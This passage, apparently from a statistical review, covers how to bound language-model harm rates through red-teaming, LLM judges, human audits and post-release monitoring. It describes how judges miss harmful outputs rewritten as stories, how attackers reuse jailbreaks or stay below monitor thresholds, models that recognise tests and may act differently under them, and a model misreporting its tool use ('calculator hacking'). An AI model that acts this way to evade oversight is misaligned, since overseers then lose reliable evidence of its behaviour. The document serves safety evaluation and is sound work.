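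Π (1 − p·s/(s + j)), with the product over j = 0 to m − 1 and s = (1 − ρ)/ρ.

A rougher method uses the *design effect*, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to the survey statistician Leslie Kish. It is the actual variance of an estimate divided by the variance that independent trials would give. For clusters of equal size m it is about

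1 + (m − 1)ρ,

and dividing the number of prompts by it gives an effective sample size. Kaur's examples use ρ = 0.1, which gives a design effect of 1.9 with ten prompts per template and 3.4 with 25. The table applies both methods to 300 prompts and a model at exactly 1%.

| Templates × prompts | ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Chance of a clean run, design effect | Chance of a clean run, beta-binomial |
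|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 × 10 | 0 | 1 | 300 | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 30 × 10 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 158 | 20% | 12% |
| 12 × 25 | 0.1 | 3.4 | 88 | 41% | 23% |
| 30 × 10 | 1 | 10 | 30 | 74% | 74% |

The two methods disagree in the middle rows because the design effect describes variance, not the probability of seeing no harm. Kaur advises against putting the effective sample size into the Clopper–Pearson formula, which is meant for a whole number of independent trials, and recommends the beta-binomial model instead.

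Both methods need a value for ρ, which can't be estimated from a clean run because 300 harmless outputs look the same whatever the correlation. The team has to take an upper limit from earlier data. In the beta-binomial model, a higher ρ always makes a clean run more likely, so using an upper limit is conservative. A team with no such data should assume ρ = 1 and count templates rather than outputs.

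### Prompts and repeated answers

Sampling several answers to one prompt also creates clusters. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which measured how often language models name individual people, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts, five from each of four models. The correlation within prompts was 0.258, so the design effect was 5.9 and the 2,400 answers carried about as much information as 407 independent ones. That topic is far from red-teaming, so correlations for harmful outputs could be higher or lower.

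Kaur gives a safety example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced at least one response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. The 95% interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive individual responses, and the card doesn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were judged this way. Each of the four prompts could have produced between one and five, so the observed rate per response was between 0.24% and 1.2% and could have been above or below a 1% tolerance.

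The unit that counts as an independent trial depends on the claim. If the claim is about one prompt, separately sampled answers are independent trials, and 299 harmless answers put that prompt's harm rate below 1%. If the claim is about a population of prompts, the team needs 299 prompts, however many answers it samples from each.

### How a judge's errors change the harm rate

So far the recorded outcome has been the true one. Now suppose a judge flags a harmful output with probability r, the *catch rate*, and a harmless one with probability f, the *false alarm rate*. The probability that an output gets flagged is

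p_J = r·p + f·(1 − p) = f + (r − f)·p.

If r is above f, the flagged rate rises with the harm rate. The hypothesis "the harm rate is at least p0" is therefore equivalent to "the flagged rate is at least f + (r − f)·p0". Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, base their certification test on this threshold. Solving for p gives the correction that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, take from a 1978 result by Rogan and Gladen:

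p = (p_J − f)/(r − f).

If a judge catches 60% of harmful outputs and raises no false alarms, an upper bound of 1% on the flagged rate implies one of 1%/0.6, or about 1.7%, on the harm rate. To show that the harm rate is below 1%, the team must show the flagged rate is below 0.6%. With the even mixture, now spread from 0 to 0.6%, a clean run takes 750 trials instead of 449.

If a team ignores the failures its scorer misses, its chance of a false release grows the longer it tests. A model with a true failure rate of exactly 1% gets through 299 trials without a flag 17% of the time. If the team uses the even mixture against 1% and never stops testing, it is certain to release the model eventually, because the flagged rate is below 1%.

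False alarms only add flags, so they can't cause a false release if the team doesn't correct for them. But they can make release nearly impossible. If f is 1%, even a model that never causes harm has a flagged rate of 1%. Teams usually have people review every flagged output, which removes the false alarms and leaves only the misses.

### When the catch rate is uncertain

Nobody knows r exactly. Suppose the judge caught 60 of 100 outputs that people had labelled harmful, so the team uses 60% for r. If the true rate is 50%, a model at the tolerance has a flagged rate of 0.5%, but the team tests against 0.6%. If the team keeps sampling, it is again certain to make a false release eventually.

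The team therefore has to allocate part of α to the catch rate. It could use half of its 5% for a lower limit on r, which for 60 out of 100 is 49.7%, and the other half to test the flagged rate, now against a threshold of 0.497%. A false release can happen only if the true catch rate is below the limit or the evidence crosses its boundary by chance. Each has probability at most 2.5%, so the total is at most 5%. With the even mixture, a clean run now takes about 1,080 trials. More flagging trials can't remove the need for this correction, because they don't measure what the judge misses.

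Feng and colleagues instead widen the test's margin by the estimated variance of r and f. Their threshold uses a normal approximation and a sample size fixed in advance. In an example with a tolerance of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels, they find that every practical method has much less power than one that uses the exact values of r and f. At a tolerance of 1%, the approximation would be unreliable, because 100 randomly chosen outputs would contain about one harmful example from which to estimate r.

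A team can collect additional harmful examples from a weaker model. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction remains unbiased when the calibration set has a different proportion of positive cases, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) uses the term "judge invariance" for the corresponding condition for reusing a calibration on other models, and notes that the correction becomes unstable when r − f is small. Measurements on attack outputs give reason to doubt both that the judge's error rates stay the same across models and that r − f is large enough for a stable correction.

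### Measured errors on attack outputs

In *AILuminate Security*, Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) tested five candidate judges for a jailbreak benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, using 921 human-labelled items and a range of attack techniques. The judge they chose missed 17.1% of harmful outputs and flagged 29.7% of harmless ones. The other four missed between 11% and 85% of harmful outputs, and the one that missed 11% flagged 76% of harmless ones. MLCommons describes these error rates as "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions".

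For the chosen judge, r − f is 0.532. At a tolerance of 1%, the team would have to distinguish a flagged rate of 29.7% from one of 30.2%. That would take about 44,000 trials on average even for a model that never causes harm, and an error of half a percentage point in f would erase the difference.

How often a judge misses harmful outputs also depends on the model's writing style. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 outputs, half of them harmful, as stories. Human annotators gave the rewritten outputs the same labels as the originals, but three of the four judges missed more of the harmful ones. The last two columns of the table show how often a model that produces harmful outputs in exactly 1% of trials would pass 299 trials with none caught.

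| Judge | Misses, original style | Misses, story style | False release, original style | False release, story style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% | 7.1% | 15% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 22% | 41% |
| LLaMA Guard | 4% | 2% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 5.3% | 7.1% |

WildGuard's misses rose from one to six, but with only 50 harmful outputs, the exact figures are uncertain. It did much worse under deliberate attack, missing all of the harmful content when Eiras and colleagues added harmless text around it. A red team that discovers a new attack style halfway through a run may therefore also change the catch rate, in which case the earlier calibration no longer applies.

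*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the worst results for automated judges. It covers five attacks on four open models, with 6,642 human labels. On a subset balanced between harmful and harmless outputs, the judges did little better than chance. The HarmBench judge was right on 45% of one model's answers to direct requests and on 58% of another's. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), the same judge agreed with human labels 82% of the time. Part of the gap probably comes from selection, because the humans in the first study labelled only outputs that another judge had already flagged, and these are likely to be the hard cases. The study also can't provide an overall catch rate, because that would require labelling outputs that judge had passed.

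Adding more judges does little to fix unreliable scoring. On several kinds of harmful request in the coin-flip study, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still usually wrong. Asking one judge repeatedly is similarly limited, because ten correlated verdicts carry less information than ten independent ones. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) accounts for this by applying the design effect to repeated verdicts on the same item.

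### Random human audits

A team can avoid assuming anything about the catch rate if people label a random sample of the outputs during the run itself. Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2025), in *Prediction-Powered E-Values*, show how to include these labels in a bet. Let e(judge) be the factor by which the evidence would change if the judge's verdict were correct, and e(human) the factor given the human label. A person labels the output with a known probability π. The evidence is multiplied by

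e(judge) if nobody labels the output, or

e(judge) + [e(human) − e(judge)]/π if someone does.

On average this equals e(human), however bad the judge is. If the original bet was a test martingale or supermartingale, Ville's inequality still applies, so the team may check after every trial. The team may also change π or replace the judge during the run, provided it bases those changes only on past data.

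The factor must never be negative, so π must be at least 1 − a/b, where a and b are the smallest and largest factors in the original bet. For a bet at q = 0.5%, a is 0.5 and b is 1.005, so people would have to label just over half of the outputs. A bet at q = 0.9% lowers the minimum to about 10% but needs 2,968 clean trials, so people still label about 300 outputs. At that minimum, one miss found by an auditor reduces the evidence to zero. If people label 20% of outputs instead, a miss only halves the evidence, but this requires about 590 labels.

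At a 1% tolerance, the team needs at least about 300 labels, as with the random labelling of Xu and colleagues, unless it assumes something about the judge's accuracy. This is because only the audits can reveal harm if the judge misses all of it. Csillag and colleagues often cut data costs by a factor of 100 to 1,000, but in other applications.

Simulations support the claim that random audits protect against bad judges. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested a related method with audit rates of 5% to 15%, or 500 to 1,500 labels. The method stayed valid when the judges were biased, when the correlation between their errors rose from about 0.16 to 0.82, and when they all failed together on about 8% of items. It also needed fewer human labels than the comparison methods.

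Audits assume that the human labels are correct. In the coin-flip study, a review of 90 labelling assignments found 95% agreement on whether an output was harmful. If auditors missed 5% of harmful outputs, a 1% bound would rise only to 1.05%. If they wrongly marked 5% of harmless outputs as harmful, almost no model could pass. A second person should therefore review every output that an auditor marks as harmful.

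## From the tested inputs to deployment

Accurate labels and a valid boundary support a claim about the inputs a team tested, but deciding whether to release the model requires a claim about the inputs it will receive in deployment, from other people with different aims.

Write Q for the distribution of test inputs, P for the distribution of inputs in deployment, and h(x) for the probability that input x yields a harmful output. The two harm rates are

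p_Q = Σ Q(x)·h(x) and p_P = Σ P(x)·h(x), summing over all inputs x.

Testing can show that p_Q is below the tolerance. To release the model, the team has to infer that p_P is below it too.

### Two assumptions that link test and deployment

Suppose a model refuses harmful requests in every language except one, in which it always complies. Harmful requests in that language make up one test prompt in 100,000, but 30% of inputs after release. The even mixture of bets needs 449 clean trials to conclude that p_Q is below 1%, and the model passes all of them with probability 0.99999^449, or 99.6%. The conclusion is correct, since p_Q is 0.001%, but the harm rate in deployment, p_P, is 30%. Making these requests rarer in the test and more common in deployment can bring p_Q arbitrarily close to 0 and p_P arbitrarily close to 1. As Kaur points out, a clean result on Q places no upper limit on p_P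 unless some assumption links the two distributions.

One possible assumption is that no input is more than B times likelier in deployment than in the test. If P(x) ≤ B·Q(x) for every x, then

p_P = Σ P(x)·h(x) ≤ B × Σ Q(x)·h(x) = B·p_Q.

With B = 20, a tested bound of 1% becomes a deployment bound of 20%. For a deployment bound of 1%, the team has to test against 0.05%, which takes about 9,000 clean trials with the even mixture. In the language example, B is 30,000.

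Another possible assumption limits the *total variation* d, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of inputs. Since h(x) is never above 1, shifting a share d of the probability onto more dangerous inputs adds at most d to the harm rate:

p_P ≤ p_Q + d.

This bound allows for deployment inputs that never occur in the test, for which B would be infinite. But it is useful only if d is smaller than the tolerance. With d = 5%, a bound of 1% on the tested inputs becomes 6% in deployment.

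The two assumptions can also be combined. If the limit B holds for all inputs except a group that makes up a share ε of deployment traffic, then p_P ≤ B·p_Q + ε. With B = 5, a bound of 0.1% on p_Q and ε = 0.5%, the bound on p_P is 1%.

Comparing samples of test inputs and real inputs can refute a claimed B or d but can't confirm it. If any feature occurs in a share a of test inputs and a larger share b of real ones, then d is at least b − a and B is at least b/a. These are only lower limits, because the distributions may differ more in some feature that nobody measured.

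A team can instead guarantee an upper limit by design. If it draws 5% of its test inputs at random from real traffic, every real input has at least a twentieth of its deployment probability in the test, so B is at most 20. This gains nothing over testing on real traffic alone, because the 9,000 clean trials that B = 20 requires would include about 450 draws from real traffic, which would have been enough by themselves. A company can also limit d. If it opens a new feature to at most 0.3% of its traffic and nothing else changes, d is at most 0.3%. Both designs rely on future traffic resembling past traffic, apart from the new feature.

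### Ordinary users

Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries from the public chat collection LMSYS-Chat-1M. On a scale where identical texts score 1, prompts within the same benchmark had an average similarity of 0.18 to 0.19, while benchmark prompts and real queries averaged about 0.056. Word counts and a neural text encoder gave nearly the same result. The two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries, so using both does little to cover real use.

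These similarities don't give a value for B or d. Most of the real queries come from ordinary use, so the comparison also doesn't show how much the benchmarks differ from real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of attack traffic and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI measured a much clearer gap in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own conversations and task records as tests or real use. It labelled 5.38% of the real ones as tests, and between 98.9% and 100% of those from six kinds of traditional evaluation. Even for the evaluation with the lowest figure, d is at least about 93%, and the estimated lower limit on B is about 85 (or 37 after allowing for the sample of only 360). The evaluations covered scheming, coding and mathematics, among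 other things. Neither linking bound could turn these evaluations' results into a useful limit on harm rates in everyday use, though they weren't designed to estimate those rates.

The paper is mainly about a way to narrow the gap. The researchers take conversations that users had with an earlier model, remove identifying details, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and have the new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.12% of these simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones.

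The method was used to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in 20 ways, and the forecasts were then compared with real traffic. For categories whose rate had changed by at least half, the method usually predicted the direction of the change correctly. But over all 20 categories, it was no more accurate on average than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

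Most of that error came from differences between the simulation software and the live product. Without them, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5, which the change in user messages would explain. A team that used 2.5 as a safety factor would test against 0.4% and need about 1,130 clean trials. This is a reasonable allowance for ordinary use, but not a guarantee, because the figure comes from 20 kinds of misbehaviour in one release. Traffic also changes over time, and misbehaviour rates often varied more within one model's lifetime than between successive models, although changes to system prompts may explain part of this.

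Replayed conversations can also miss rare harms, since a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million.

### Attackers who keep trying

The average harm rate is the wrong target for attackers, because they may need only one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability 1/10,000, the chance of at least one success in 10,000 independent attempts is

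1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 = 63%.

At a harm rate of 1%, 69 attempts are enough for an even chance.

To keep the chance of any success in N attempts at or below 5%, the success rate must be at most about 0.05/N. Showing this with the even mixture takes about 88 clean trials for each attempt attackers will make, or 880,000 trials for 10,000 attempts. The public bounty for Claude Fable 5's safeguards drew about 100,000 attempts, which would require 8.8 million clean trials.

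These figures assume independent attempts. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that successes accumulate differently for near-copies of one prompt, independent variations and adaptive attacks. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 always works and the others never do. Someone who picks one prompt at random and repeats it has a 0.01% chance of success, however many times they try, while someone who picks a prompt at random for each attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 10,000 attempts. The paper recommends choosing the numbers of attempts in advance and reporting the success rate at each.

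Repeated attempts can succeed even without an attack-specific prompt. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes an experiment with 100 such attempts at each of 50 harmful goals. By an informal manual count, at least one attempt succeeded for about 42% of the goals.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such successes from much smaller tests. They estimate the probability of harm for each test query, even if every sampled answer was harmless. If p_i is this probability for query i, the chance of at least one harmful answer in n queries is

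1 − Π (1 − p_i), with the product over i = 1 to n.

The most dangerous queries contribute much of this risk, and a small test probably won't include them, so Jones and colleagues extrapolate. They convert each query's probability p_i to a score, −ln(−ln p_i). They then take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed it. Extending the line gives a forecast for the worst query in a larger sample.

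In tests about dangerous chemical and biological substances, the researchers used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Such forecasts are useful for finding weaknesses before release, but they are too low too often for a release rule with a 5% error limit.

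The method also assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution and that attackers don't adapt. But attackers who find a working prompt will reuse it and may publish it. P then shifts towards the inputs with the highest h(x), and a value of B that was correct on release day can become wrong by any factor. If attackers can choose P after learning where the model fails, the only limit on their success rate is the harm rate of the worst input they can find.

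Repeating whole campaigns helps, but the result applies only to attackers whose skill, tools and time are similar to the red team's. The argument that red-teaming is harder than real use holds only if the red team outperforms all later attackers, including those who can build on one another's discoveries.

### Behaviour that changes under test

Both linking bounds assume that h(x) is the same in the test as in deployment. The assumption fails if a model infers that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result, even if the inputs have the same distribution in both settings.

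Suppose a model recognizes a share s of test trials and causes no harm in them, but otherwise has harm rate p. Its tested harm rate is then (1 − s)·p. A judge who misses a share s of harmful outputs lowers the measured rate by the same factor. With s = 90%, a tested bound of 1% allows a deployment rate as high as 10%. If the model recognizes every test, a clean result is compatible with any deployment rate, however many trials the team runs.

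Current models are good at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models a mixture of test and real transcripts. Each model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one between 76% and 89% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family. The researchers deliberately elicited these judgments, so the scores don't show that models think about testing without a prompt or act on their conclusion.

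Developers also check models' written reasoning for signs that they recognize a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being evaluated in about 9% of transcripts from one alignment test. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI found such remarks in 27% of GPT-5.2's transcripts from tests for scheming, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. A model may also recognize a test without mentioning it, so the true rates of recognition in these tests are probably higher.

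The evidence on whether recognition changes behaviour is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) contrasts two studies. In one, adding or removing statements about being tested had little effect on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. In the other, such statements made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often on a safety benchmark. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which editing such statements changed how often a model acted covertly. A model may also behave worse in a test if it believes its actions have no real consequences. A team therefore can't assume that the test result is too optimistic or too pessimistic, and it has no general value of s to use as a correction.

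Souly, Kirk and colleagues, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, report that the UK AI Security Institute tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research and found no confirmed cases. This result is less reassuring about the models' behavior in real use if they could recognize the tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation. That was sensible, because more trials of the same kind wouldn't have solved the problem. Li and colleagues recommend publishing each test's results with a measure of how recognizable the test is.

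### Monitoring after release

Once the model is in use, the team can keep scoring its outputs and raise an alarm if the harm rate rises. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists new users, model updates and adversarial use among the possible causes. Unlike a release test, monitoring limits how often false alarms occur, and theory describes how long it takes to detect a real rise. The null hypothesis is now that the harm rate has not risen, so α no longer limits the chance of leaving an unsafe model in use.

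The classic method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. Suppose the normal harm rate is 0.5% and the team wants to detect a jump to 2%. Each harmful output adds ln(2%/0.5%) = 1.386 to a running sum, and each harmless one subtracts 0.0152. The sum resets to zero whenever it would go negative, so a long run of harmless outputs can't push it far below zero, which could hide a later change. After a jump to 2%, the sum rises by an average of I = 0.0128 per trial.

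If the alarm sounds at ln γ, the average time to a false alarm is at least γ trials, and the average delay after a real change is about

(ln γ)/I.

For γ = 100,000, this is about 900 trials. Tartakovsky and colleagues explain that, to a first approximation as γ grows, no method with the same false alarm limit can do better in the worst case when the data are independent.

In 1998 Lai extended this theory to dependent data. He replaced each probability with one conditional on all earlier observations, and required the average log-evidence per trial after a change to converge to a positive value I. Under further conditions on how often this average strays from I, he proved that (ln γ)/I is still the shortest possible worst-case delay in the limit, and that CUSUM achieves it.

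Lai also proposed a different limit on false alarms. An average time of 100,000 trials doesn't rule out a cluster of early false alarms, so he limited the probability of a false alarm in any stretch of m trials to α. With dependent data, CUSUM may also have to recalculate the evidence for every possible starting point of the change. His windowed rule considers only the last m or so starting points, and sounds the alarm when the log-evidence from any of them reaches

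ln(2m/α).

An alarm within a given stretch of m trials can come from at most 2m starting points. The evidence from each starting point is a separate bet that a change has occurred. If no change has occurred, then by Ville's inequality the evidence from any one of them reaches 2m/α with probability at most α/(2m). Adding these probabilities shows that the chance of a false alarm in the stretch is at most α. With m = 2,000 and α = 5%, the threshold ln(2m/α) is 11.3 and the delay in the example is about 880 trials.

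The false alarm limit holds for any m and doesn't require independence, as long as every conditional harm rate stays at or below 0.5% when nothing is wrong. Lai's result that the delay is the shortest possible is again a limit theorem. It requires ln m to be small compared with ln(1/α), but here ln m is 7.6 and ln(1/α) is 3.0. *Modeling and Quickest Detection of a Rapidly Approaching Object* (2023) notes another restriction, that the probabilities after a change must not depend on when the change began. A jailbreak that spreads gradually violates this condition, because the harm rate depends on how long people have been sharing it.

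An attacker who knows about the monitor can also try to stay below its threshold. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) bounds the damage for a related rule that mixes bets on many possible harm rates. Before any alarm in a deployment of H episodes, the number of harmful events can exceed the expected number by at most about

√(H·L/2),

where L is the logarithm of the evidence that a single bet needs to trigger the alarm. With a million episodes and L = 10, the limit is about 2,200 extra harmful events. The bound holds however the attacker varies the harm rate, but it allows far too many events if each is serious.

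### Detecting a changed model

If the concern is that a model has changed, for example after an update, the team can keep the prompts fixed and compare versions. Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, send each prompt to both the original and the current model and score the two answers from 0 to 1. A small neural network φ learns from earlier batches how the scores differ. If b is the original model's score and b′ the current model's, each new prompt multiplies the evidence by

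(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε.

The constant ε sets how much change the auditor will tolerate, and an alarm sounds when the evidence reaches 1/α.

The researchers removed the safety training from three open models, producing ten altered versions of each, and scored the answers for toxicity. With up to 2,000 prompts per test, the method detected even the Llama 3 versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time, and it needed fewer prompts to detect larger changes. When they compared a model with itself, using up to 4,000 prompts, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%. In a separate comparison of two models' translations, 100 prompts were nearly always enough to detect a difference.

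Rare harms would take longer to detect. If the harm rate rises from 0.5% to 2% and the auditor sets the tolerance to zero, even the best bet of this form needs about 620 prompts on average, and the network would first have to learn that bet. Richter and colleagues also warn that the test isn't designed to find isolated changes such as backdoors, which cause harm only after a particular trigger. Because the prompts stay fixed, the test also can't detect a change in users or attackers.

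### When one harmful event is too many

Any monitor that counts harmful events can raise an alarm only after some have occurred. In the CUSUM example, about 18 harmful outputs occur during a delay of 880 trials at a harm rate of 2%. If people score only one conversation in 1,000, about 17,600 occur before the alarm. Rarer harms don't reduce the number of events needed. To detect a rise from one harmful output per million to four, with a window of 10 million conversations and α = 5%, Lai's rule needs about 7.8 million scored conversations and 31 harmful outputs.

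Such a monitor is useful for harms that are tolerable in small numbers, because the developer can fix or withdraw the model before thousands more occur. It can also reveal that a linking assumption was wrong. But the developer can't retract dangerous instructions that someone has already copied, and even an alarm at the first harmful event could at most prevent later ones.

For harms of this kind, a monitor has to act before the user receives the whole answer. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) study a simple monitor of this type in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*. A second model scores the output as it appears, and the monitor raises an alarm as soon as the score falls below a fixed threshold. They set the threshold with labelled examples to keep the false alarm rate below a chosen limit. On maths problems, the monitor caught wrong answers after about half the text, earlier than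 E-valuator did.

The monitor's performance depended heavily on the scoring model. It caught nearly all harmful outputs in one dataset with a scorer trained for the task, but fewer than 80% in conversations from an Anthropic red-teaming exercise with the general-purpose classifier Llama Guard. The false alarm guarantee requires labelled examples from the same distribution as the deployment data, so an unexpected change in P can invalidate the monitor as well as the original test.

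Suppose a monitor blocks 80% of harmful answers in time, and each attack has the same chance of getting past it. An attack that succeeded once in 10,000 attempts now succeeds once in 50,000, and the chance of at least one success in 10,000 attempts falls from 63% to 18%. To bring that chance below 5%, the monitor would have to block about 95% of harmful answers, including those from attackers who are trying to evade it.
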